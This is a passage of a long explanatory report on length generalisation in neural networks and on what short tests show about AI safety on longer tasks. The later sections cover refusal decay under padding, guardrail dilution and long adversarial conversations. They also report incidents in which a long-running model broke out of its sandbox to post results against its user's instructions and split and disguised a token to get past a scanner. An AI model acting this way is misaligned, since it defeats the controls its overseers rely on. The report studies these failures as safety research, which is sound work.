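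Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealised learner, extended to handle signposts, can learn to simulate any Turing machine in this way. The number of signposts has to grow with the tape, so the vocabulary must be unlimited, but a model with a context window of N tokens would need only about N/2 signposts. Each training example starts at a random point in the series of signposts, so the model encounters all of them even though every example is short. The designer has to choose a maximum length in advance, as with the random position numbers of Ruoss and colleagues.

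### Results with ordinary training

Kraus and colleagues checked whether the formats help under ordinary gradient descent by training transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and testing them up to length 60. One task was to decide whether a string contained an even (E) or odd (O) number of 1s. For the input 0010100, the usual format records the result after every symbol (E E O O E E E), while the new format records only the starting value and each change (E O E). Models trained on the new format generalised well to twice the training length, but those trained on the usual one failed.

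Signposts alone extended good performance on tracking five objects through swaps to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. Signposts also helped with evaluating logical formulas. Kraus and colleagues report the best three of seven runs for each format, which they chose partly by performance on problems longer than those in training. The results therefore show that the formats can help, but not how well a typical run would do.

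They also tried similar formats on three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without retraining them. Numbered markers in the worked examples generally improved results on formulas and swaps, especially for longer problems. In another test, the models were much better at giving the final values of variables in a short piece of code when comments recorded each variable's old and new values. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the marker tests went no further than length 30.

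### How long the training examples must be

The guarantee for C-RASP is that some training length is enough, but it does not specify which. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for ways to calculate such a length. They studied a learner that sees every input up to a given length with its correct label and chooses the simplest rule that fits.

If the correct rule is a finite automaton with c states, this learner needs to see every input of up to 2c − 2 symbols, but none longer. An automaton that checks whether the number of 1s is even has two states, so the empty string and the six binary strings of one or two symbols are enough. An automaton that behaved the same way up to 40 symbols and differently after that would need dozens of extra states to count that far, so the learner would reject it as more complex. But seeing every input soon becomes impractical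 as c grows. With 20 states, the learner would need all of the about 550 billion binary strings of up to 38 symbols.

For more powerful kinds of rules, a sufficient length may be impossible to calculate. Chen and colleagues prove that it is impossible for context-free grammars, which describe the languages that a machine with a stack can recognise. If the length could be calculated, a program could decide whether two grammars described the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length. No program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

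Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, also prove that for C-RASP programs with only two layers of counting, the training length needed in the worst case grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. This is because these programs can encode the question of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general.

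Yang and colleagues find a bound on the required training length for transformers with fixed precision throughout, like those used in practice. The bound is exponential in the size of the transformer, and they prove that some tasks require examples that long. For a model with billions of parameters, that is too long to be usable.

These are worst cases, and a particular task may need much shorter examples. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit additions could not add 20-digit numbers, although models trained on 30 digits could generalise to 60. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalisation in transformers, but argues that the lack of a computable bound leads to paradoxes.

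### Could a preference for short programs be enough?

According to a different argument, a learner's total error is limited if it prefers short programs strongly enough, even if later inputs are unlike earlier ones. *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at Goodfire AI, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, explains this argument and extends part of it to networks.

Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over all possible programs. It gives more weight to shorter programs and reduces the weight of those that predict badly. If a program of K bits always gives the right answer, the method's expected total error over any number of predictions is at most K bits, where the error on each prediction is log₂(1/p) bits and p is the probability the method assigned to the correct answer.

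For example, if the correct program takes 1,000 bits to describe, the method can make at most 100 errors in which it gives the right answer a probability of only 1/1,024, because each one uses up 10 of those bits. The bound holds even if the inputs do not come from a fixed distribution, so they could all be short at first and then become much longer.

The method gives twins less weight but does not exclude them. If the condition "copy strings of more than 40 symbols" adds 30 bits to the shortest description of reversal, the twin starts with about a billionth of reversal's weight. Examples of up to 40 symbols don't change this ratio, so the method would still strongly favour reversal on strings of 41 symbols.

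The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so they could all come on the first long inputs. It also assumes that the learner receives the correct answer after each prediction and updates its weights. A network deployed with fixed weights can repeat the same error on every long input, so there is no limit to the number of errors it can make.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but *From SLT to AIT* proves similar bounds for two more limited learners. One averages over programs with fixed limits on length, memory and running time. The other averages over all parameter settings of a neural network, starting from a uniform prior and updating by Bayes' rule. Its bound depends on how much of the parameter space gives nearly correct predictions on every possible input. If very few settings remain nearly correct on long inputs, the bound is too weak to be useful.

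Neither result covers ordinary training, in which gradient descent finds a single setting of the parameters. A rule that is short when written as a program may also take up only a tiny part of a network's parameter space. *From SLT to AIT* presents a link between program length and the share of parameter space a rule takes up as a conjecture that is probably false for neural networks in general. It might hold for some designs that can simulate a computer, such as transformers with a chain of thought, but the post does not prove this. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the wrong rule if the network's design made that rule easier to represent.

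### Which assumptions trained networks meet

The guarantees differ in both what they assume about the learner and what they require it to have seen:

| Source | How the learner must choose its rule | What it must see |
|---|---|---|
| He and Wu | Any method, if its rule uses only finitely many situations | Every input up to a length that grows with its number of states |
| *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* and Kraus and colleagues | Prefer simple transformers that use relative positions | Every input up to an unknown length |
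| Chen and colleagues | Choose the simplest rule that fits | Every input up to a length that depends on the correct rule |
| *From SLT to AIT* | Average over all programs or parameter settings | The correct answer after each prediction |

Ordinary trained networks have finite precision, and many fit their training examples almost perfectly, but they are trained on only a sample of the possible inputs, except in very small problems such as reversing five bits. Nobody has shown that gradient descent generally finds the simplest rule that fits. He and Wu's addition machines fitted all their short validation sums but learned a wrong rule, even though the same design could represent the correct one.

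He and Wu's machine meets one demanding assumption by construction, because its memory returns exact matches and gives no information about position. Its controller is still an ordinary recurrent network with continuous hidden values. He and Wu added noise during training to push these values towards a few distinct states, but this did not always work. One machine learned to follow steps around a ring of five places, but its accuracy fell from 95.6% on lengths 41–90 to 50.1% on lengths 441–490. The perfect reversals of a million symbols are therefore strong experimental results, but the theorem did not guarantee them.

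Checking a finished system in every situation it can meet can also guarantee correct behaviour, regardless of the length of its training examples. Schuurmans did this by testing all 29 prompts of his universal machine. Doing the same for a trained recurrent controller would require first showing that its hidden values stay within a finite set of distinct states, then checking the action it takes in each.

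## Can training produce a network that runs programs far longer than it saw?

Training has produced small networks that run procedures dozens to thousands of times longer than any they saw in training, with no errors in testing. This requires near-perfect accuracy at each step, because one mistake can spoil everything after it. If each line of a run has a 0.9999 chance of being right, independently of the others, a run of 7,552 lines has only about a 47% chance of being entirely right. The successful networks work in small, exact steps that are much the same in short and long runs, but their designers built in much of that structure.

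### How errors add up

If each step is right with probability p and nothing corrects a mistake, t independent steps are all right with probability p^t. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate the length H at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of a perfect run | Steps at a 99% chance |
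|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 690,000 | 10,000 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a network run about ten times as many lines with the same chance of success. To have a 99% chance of completing 7,552 lines, it can average no more than about one error in 750,000 lines.

In practice, errors often depend on earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When they planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this problem.

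A wrong value can also persist because the next step starts from it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small language model number 400 records one after another, and in 20 runs it never miscounted. Serval then raised one of the model's recorded answers by ten, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

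*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language models on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline but not an established law. It suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

Repeated attempts can lower the error rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of more than a million steps by sampling several answers at each step and accepting the first to get enough votes. Voting helps less if the attempts tend to make the same mistake, and a few steps needed many more votes than the rest.

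The independence formula can also overestimate the chance of an error. If every step repeats an input that the model always handles correctly, a run of any length can be free of errors, as with the 29 prompts of Schuurmans's universal machine.

### Rounding after every step

One way to train a network that runs programs far longer than it saw is to keep the inputs to each step exact. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network of 321 parameters to multiply binary numbers on a grid. The grid starts with the products of all pairs of bits, one from each number. The network then adds these products along the diagonals and carries. It applies the same rule to every cell, using only the 3 × 3 block around it, and rounds the result to a whole number. If a cell should contain 2 and the network calculates 2.3, the next step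 still starts from exactly 2.

Wei trained the network on single steps from multiplications of 2- to 6-bit numbers. It then multiplied 50 random pairs of 4,096-bit numbers without error, taking about 4,100 steps for each. No cell in this procedure needs to hold a number above 3, so the number of different blocks is finite, however large the grid is.

Rounding removes only errors smaller than half a unit. Wei also trained transformers and a Mamba network on the same single steps. The networks learned these steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid.

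### A transformer that executes programs

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer to run whatever program it receives. The programs are written in MicroPy, a small Turing-complete language with function calls, conditions, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to process them as lists of bits.

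At each step the model receives the program's definitions, the current values of its variables and objects, and its unfinished calls. The model then writes the next step, which is either a lookup or the simplification of an expression. There are only finitely many kinds of lookup and simplification, so training can cover all of them.

A full record of these steps would soon overflow the context window. Xu and colleagues avoid this with a rule from *PENCIL* (2025). The model marks where each part of the calculation begins and where its result is. When a part is finished, ordinary software deletes its intermediate steps and keeps the result. Here is a simplified evaluation of "not (true and false)". The sign ▸ marks the start of an unfinished part, and if(a, b, c) means b if a is true and c otherwise.

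| Step | Text in the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | not(and(true, false)) |
| 2 | not(and(true, false)) ▸ and(true, false) |
| 3 | not(and(true, false)) ▸ if(true, false, false) |
| 4 | not(and(true, false)) ▸ false |
| 5 | not(false) |
| 6 | if(false, false, true) |
| 7 | true |

The window only needs room for the definitions, the current data and the unfinished work, so its size depends on how much memory a program uses, not on how long it runs. For example, to copy 1,000 symbols, the five-state copying machine takes about a thousand times as many steps as it uses squares of tape.

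The transformer has 59.5 million parameters and a window of 4,096 tokens. Xu and colleagues trained it on single steps from randomly generated programs whose complete runs had at most 128 lines. To make sure that rare situations appeared, they built some of these programs around a chosen arrangement of unfinished calls. They then tested the model on hand-written programs for six tasks:

| Task | Test cases | Longest run, in lines | Largest input to a step, in tokens |
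|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bits | 9 | 422 | 725 |
| Flip bits | 9 | 572 | 774 |
| Add | 9 | 2,365 | 1,514 |
| Multiply | 9 | 7,552 | 2,197 |
| Check a solution to a logical formula | 36 | 628 | 1,398 |
| Search for a solution | 180 | 5,020 | 2,091 |

The model got every token right in all 224,708 lines. It always chooses the highest-scoring token, and each correct line leads to exactly the input on which Xu and colleagues tested the next one, so it can run each program from beginning to end.

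If the lines were independent tests, a perfect score on 224,708 of them would suggest an error rate below about one in 75,000. A run of 7,552 lines would then succeed at least 90% of the time, but a run of a million lines could still fail almost every time. Many of the lines also repeat the same few operations, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of program.

### What the context window excludes

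The longest test run was about 60 times as long as the longest in training, but the input to each step never exceeded 2,197 tokens, within the 4,096-token limit used in training. The model generalised to longer runs and new programs, but it was not tested on inputs beyond its training window.

The result does not cover programs whose definitions, current data and unfinished calls take up more than 4,096 tokens. Multiplying 10-bit numbers already fills more than half the window, so much larger numbers would not fit. The model's vocabulary also has a fixed set of names for objects. MicroPy is Turing-complete, but with these limits the trained system is a finite automaton. Xu and colleagues state that their results do not establish correctness at every length. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's deletion rule with a memory outside the window.

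### How much the step format supplies

Xu and colleagues removed much of the task's difficulty through the format. An ordinary interpreter generated the correct next step for every training example, each input contained everything needed for that step, and software deleted finished work. The model still had to find the right definition or the latest value of an attribute, and copy long passages accurately.

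Versions trained on less varied data show how this can go wrong. One had to merge two lists of changes into a list of 52. It wrote 107 tokens correctly, named the wrong object in the next one, and got the remaining 200 or so right. The list was still well-formed, so its appearance would not have revealed the mistake.

The training data for another version contained no functions without arguments. On a program that used such a function, this version made seven errors in 3,544 lines, and the program failed. The average error rate of 0.2% is a poor guide to the model's reliability, because all the errors occurred around calls to functions without arguments.

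Xu and colleagues had expected that programs might contain both kinds of case. The final model's training data included both, and the model handled these two examples correctly. The researchers trained it only once, so it is unclear how often training would succeed.

### Learning from an expert's visible actions

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) gave their network less information about the computation. Their agent works on an unlimited grid, like a Turing machine with a two-dimensional tape. It sees only the symbol in its current cell. It then writes a symbol there and either stays or moves one cell up, down, left or right. Its internal state is a list of numbers h, which it multiplies by a matrix that depends on the observed symbol x:

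new h = A(x) · h

Two more sets of weights turn h into a score for each symbol the agent could write and each move it could make. The agent writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move.

Papazov and colleagues created the training data by writing a correct program for each task and recording which symbols it read and wrote and how it moved. They left out the program's internal states, so the network had to find its own way of keeping track of the calculation. During training, the network followed the recorded run and gradient descent adjusted its scores at every step, so training did not depend on the results of the network's own all-or-nothing moves.

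| Task | Training examples | Most digits in training | Most digits in testing | Steps in a test run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 | 3,850 | About 30 million |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 | 2,450 | About 12 million |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 | 600 | About 6 million |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 | 180 | About 500,000 |

The best network for each task made no errors in testing, which stopped only because the hardware ran out of memory. The runs used for training had at most 70 steps for addition and 464 for multiplication. Each test consisted of ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777 and 444. Papazov and colleagues included the repeated digits because the Neural GPU had made errors on such regular inputs.

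The symbols on the grid are exact, but nothing rounds the internal state h, so slightly wrong weights could make it drift over a long run. This may be why longer training extended the range in which the networks were correct. The designers gave h as many numbers as their own program had states, from 12 for binary addition to 108 for decimal multiplication. They had to rely on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two Turing machines behave the same way.

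### Evaluating expressions from the inside out

A universal transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can do more computation on a harder input without extra parameters. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small universal transformers to evaluate bracketed expressions. On each pass, the network counts brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions and replaces each with its value. For example, ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) becomes (1 and 1) after one pass and 1 after two. The network stops when no brackets remain.

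Ito and colleagues trained networks on expressions with one and two levels of brackets, then tested them on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. The problems covered logic, arithmetic on single digits, and ListOps, which includes operations such as finding the largest number in a list. The trained networks had between 280 and 4,416 parameters and solved every problem, including one that was 41,389 tokens long. If the order of the values doesn't matter, logic has only eight possible innermost expressions: three with "and", three with "or" and two with "not". All eight occur in expressions with a single level of brackets, and deeper expressions only combine them.

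Ordinary transformers that also reused their layers did much worse after the same training. None scored above 61% at depth 3, and by depth 10 they scored about chance or below, even though Ito and colleagues gave them the correct number of passes.

The successful networks had a built-in way to find the deepest brackets and keep separate expressions from affecting each other. They had to learn which symbols were brackets, which symbols to combine and what value each combination had. Ito and colleagues prove that a version with hand-set weights is correct at any depth. The method requires complete brackets and does not directly support long addition, where a carry passes from digit to digit.

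### What has improved since 2024

Earlier results depended much more on luck. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. All ten runs were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training examples could change how well a network did on those longer sums.

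Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained transformers to write out a whole "tape" at each step, copying the previous one with a few small changes. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, they got 98% of 100-digit additions right, and 97% of multiplications of a 100-digit number by a number of one or three digits. Results varied between training runs, though less than in earlier work. Other transformers, trained to predict the next step of randomly generated Turing machines, could do so on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. Hou and colleagues tested these transformers only one step at a time and warned that errors might accumulate over a machine's full run.

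Since then, the best results have improved from about twice the training length to dozens or thousands of times that length, and from 97% or 98% accuracy to no observed errors. Some designs also depend less on the random seed. Wei's network converged in all ten training runs, and Ito and colleagues' networks converged in 28 of 30. Papazov and colleagues report only their best networks, so their results don't show how often training succeeds.

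More training runs do not help with every task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers failed on longer inputs, whatever the seed, if the task lay outside C-RASP, the class of counting programs described earlier. Perfect accuracy somewhat beyond the training range also does not guarantee accuracy further out. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), the accuracy of a network that followed connections through a graph was perfect up to 1.6 times the training range and then collapsed.

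Some networks can learn to solve longer problems in stages. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), the network at first generalised on one kind of task only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Repeatedly doubling the problem length and training the network on its own answers raised that limit.

### The ingredients that recur

The networks with no observed errors received supervision on single steps or very short problems, used simple operations, and kept most of their data in exact form:

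| Source | What training supplied | What one step uses | What carries over exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The correct next line | Current data and unfinished calls | Text |
| Papazov and colleagues | An expert's writes and moves | One cell and the internal state | Symbols on the grid |
| Ito and colleagues | Answers to problems one or two levels deep | One innermost expression | Symbols in the expression |
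| Wei | The correct next grid | A 3 × 3 block of cells | Whole numbers |

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, tested the importance of the format directly. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on solutions written out in the manner of a Turing machine, then left out one feature at a time. Averaging their scores on the longest problems from eight tasks gives:

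| Training format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full format | 82% |
| Without first copying out the values a step needs | 71% |
| Without dividing the work into the smallest possible steps | 56% |
| Without writing out every step in order | 55% |
| No fine-tuning | 16% |

Even with the full format, accuracy on addition fell from 97% on short problems to 86.5% on long ones. The model worked in a single growing text and lacked the deletion rule that Xu and colleagues used to keep each input short.

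Exact external memory can make up for a controller's small internal memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limit described earlier for copying with a fixed memory extends to any task whose number of likely answers keeps growing, even if the network writes out its reasoning. The researchers then let a Mamba network read stored digits through movable pointers as often as it needed. After training on additions of at most five digits, it could add 1,000-digit numbers. Its gains on the Tower of Hanoi were more modest.

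In all these experiments, the researchers already knew a correct procedure and used it to generate the training steps or design the network. Papazov and colleagues point out that examples of inputs and answers are not enough in general. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from such examples alone.

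## What can be inferred about safe behaviour on tasks longer than those tested?

Passing short tests does not show that an AI system will behave safely on longer tasks. It would show this only if every fault in the system also appeared on some short task, and nobody has shown that for a deployed language model. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model because it had misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. Mathematics does not rule out guarantees for particular systems, but a guarantee needs an exact definition of safe behaviour.

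### What the inference assumes

The fifth premise of the argument set out at the start is that a system that behaved acceptably in every test up to length N will also behave acceptably on longer tasks. This depends on a version of the fourth premise, that a controller found on short inputs stays correct on long ones, with "acceptable" in place of "correct". It does not depend on universality, because a system can go wrong in the hundredth hour of a task without being Turing-complete.

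Safe behaviour on longer tasks can be inferred from tests up to length N only if every system that would ever act unacceptably does so on some task of length N or less, and the tests include such a task. Passing the tests can't establish this, because a system that acts unacceptably only on tasks longer than N would pass them too.

Length can mean the amount of text in the context window, the number of turns in a conversation, or the hours an agent works without supervision. A system that handles long documents well may still do badly in long conversations.

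Longer tasks are riskier even if the system's behaviour never changes. Suppose it passes 1,000 one-hour tests without a failure. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on such tasks is below about 0.3%. If the risk is the same in every hour, a 100-hour task could still have a 26% chance of at least one failure. We cannot tell from one-hour tests whether the risk rises in later hours.

### The argument from undecidability

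Some researchers have argued that computability theory makes it impossible to prove, by analysing the system itself, that it will never do anything harmful. Such a proof would be one way to establish safety if tests are not enough.

Their argument starts from the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and runs forever if the answer is yes or stops if the answer is no. When this new program receives its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way, so no checker is right about every program.

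Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, and states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The same reasoning applies to safety. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful if P stops. A checker that recognised every harmful program would therefore also reveal whether P stops. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) applied this argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assumed that such a system would include a program able to run everything a universal Turing machine can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program,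 which they called infeasible in theory and in practice.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. It points out that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

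Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not do this. It also compared such a machine to a person with paper and pencil, who could in principle carry out any program but chooses what to do for reasons.

The Cambridge researchers are right about what Rice's theorem excludes. It does not prevent a checker from answering "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" and being right whenever it gives one of the first two answers. Their suggestion about subroutines fits current practice less well, because many agents now write and run their own programs. But an operator can stop any program after an hour and deny it network access without predicting what it would do. The researchers also concede that complex programs may be very hard to predict in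 practice, which they consider a potentially great source of risk.

### Finite memory and particular proofs

The undecidability results assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A deterministic machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it runs without further input, it must stop or repeat a state within 2^M steps, and once it repeats a state it loops forever. An analyst could run it until then and see whether it ever did anything forbidden. If the machine receives input, the analyst has to follow every possible input from every state, but the number of states is still finite.

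This makes the question decidable, but checking every state is rarely practical. At a billion states per second, checking all the states of a 40-bit memory takes about 18 minutes, while an 80-bit memory takes 38 million years. The Neural Turing Machine memory of 128 rows described earlier holds 81,920 bits, so its number of possible states has 24,661 digits.

A proof can avoid this enumeration by covering many states at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the company's project with its partner Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*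 (2026) explains that Anthropic turned each test's expected outcome into a formal statement. Claude then wrote a proof, which the proof checker Rocq verified. Each proof shows that a test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

An input of that size has about 512 million bits, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The proofs cover all of them, including inputs of lengths that nobody tested, which is a guarantee that inference from short tests lacks.

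The guarantee applies only to 239 entry points in single-threaded programs, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. As EconoTimes notes, it does not show that the libraries have no other bugs. Claude had to patch some bugs, and it could not prove every target. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, note in *The proof is in the spec* that any checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

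It is easy to write a specification for "the program does not crash", but not for "the agent does nothing its user would object to". The proofs also cover only the libraries, so they provide no evidence about how Claude, which wrote them, behaves on long tasks.

### Refusals in padded tasks

Without a proof, the evidence has to come from tests at greater lengths. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested language models on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, with simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of its 44 tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool, so that the models could do them all before any text was added. They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of other text and measured how often each model refused. They also gave the models harmless tasks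 of the same kind.

With random tokens placed after the task, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's context limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
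| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate was lower at 200,000 tokens, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Hadeliya and colleagues give the rate as about 10% in their abstract, and in their results they describe it as half the original rate, which would be about 40%.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not do more harm. At 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, and its score on the harmful ones had collapsed too. A model in that state may fail to refuse because it has lost track of the request. A model that stopped refusing but could still complete tasks at this length would be more dangerous, and this experiment does not show how likely that is.

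More refusals did not necessarily mean that GPT-4.1-nano became safer, either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. The model also refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, so the rise in refusals did not continue at greater lengths. Sometimes a model refused only after it had begun to use its tools, when an early step might already have done harm.

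Padding lets the length change while the request stays the same. But random tokens are a poor imitation of a long task, in which most of the earlier text would be the agent's own decisions, code and tool output. GPT-4.1-nano did better with passages of fiction or Wikipedia articles than with random tokens, and worst when the padding was other tasks it had to ignore.

These scores from 2025 models show that refusal rates can rise or fall with length, but not how much they change in the models people use now.

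### Length or dilution?

Adding harmless text around a harmful request makes the whole text longer and the request a smaller share of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects in 15 guardrails, the classifiers that companies use to check a language model's inputs and outputs. They surrounded a harmful passage with neutral sentences from Wikipedia in one set of texts, and repeated the passage to fill the same length in the other.

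| Text | Harmful texts caught at 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage among neutral sentences | 76% | 25% |
| Harmful passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

Length alone reduced detection by about 18 percentage points, and neutral text increased the loss to 51 points. The guardrails still recognised safe texts about as well as before, so most of the additional errors were harmful texts they missed. The loss varied widely between guardrails. Detection fell from 86% to 0.1% for WildGuard and from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard.

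In six of the guardrails, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as the neutral text grew. The same dilution weakens a softmax search when a Neural Turing Machine has more memory rows. Deleting everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equal amount of random text instead lowered it to 24%, so the shorter input alone does not explain the improvement.

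### Long conversations

Unlike padding, a user can respond to what the model says. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. One conversation began with a request for specialised medical advice and the other with a request about building weapons. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies it judged safe.

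| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The risk per reply rose as the conversations went on, so the decline was not just the result of having more replies. If every reply had the same independent 10% chance of being unsafe, nearly all conversations of 51 replies would contain an unsafe one, but the 51st reply would still be safe 90% of the time. The risk kept rising even while the simulated user's messages became milder, which suggests that the models were influenced by what they had conceded earlier. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message classified as safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly.

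The judge, Llama Guard 4, also missed many harmful texts. In the tests by Chen, Wu and Hu, it caught only 56% of them at 256 words and 7% at 32,768. Any harmful replies it missed would make the models look safer than they were, so these misses are unlikely to explain the decline. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only two requests and three fairly small open-weight models, none among the strongest now available.

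OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give the number of a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later offer an answer that violated its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

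A more recent statement, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports further gains from May 2026. In long conversations that gradually became riskier, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the safeguards still failed. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The gains do show that training can strengthen safeguards in long conversations, so the declines in other experiments need not be permanent.

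### A long-running agent in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the most direct counterexample to the inference, which arose when staff began internal use of a model that OpenAI had designed to work on its own for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark where participants compete to train a small language model in the fewest steps. Its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up on that step. A half-hour test would have ended before the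 breach.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a secret string that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran, so that the complete string was never exposed to the scanner. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

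OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training on this skill made a model stay within its instructions for longer. After adding a monitor that reviews each run as a whole, the company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The copying experiments test the same network on longer strings, whereas these incidents involved a new model as well as longer runs. The model's persistence made OpenAI's longer runs possible and also led it to look for ways around restrictions. Tests of an earlier model that gave up when blocked would have been a poor guide to the new model's behaviour, even if they had lasted as long.

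### Where the comparison with addition breaks down

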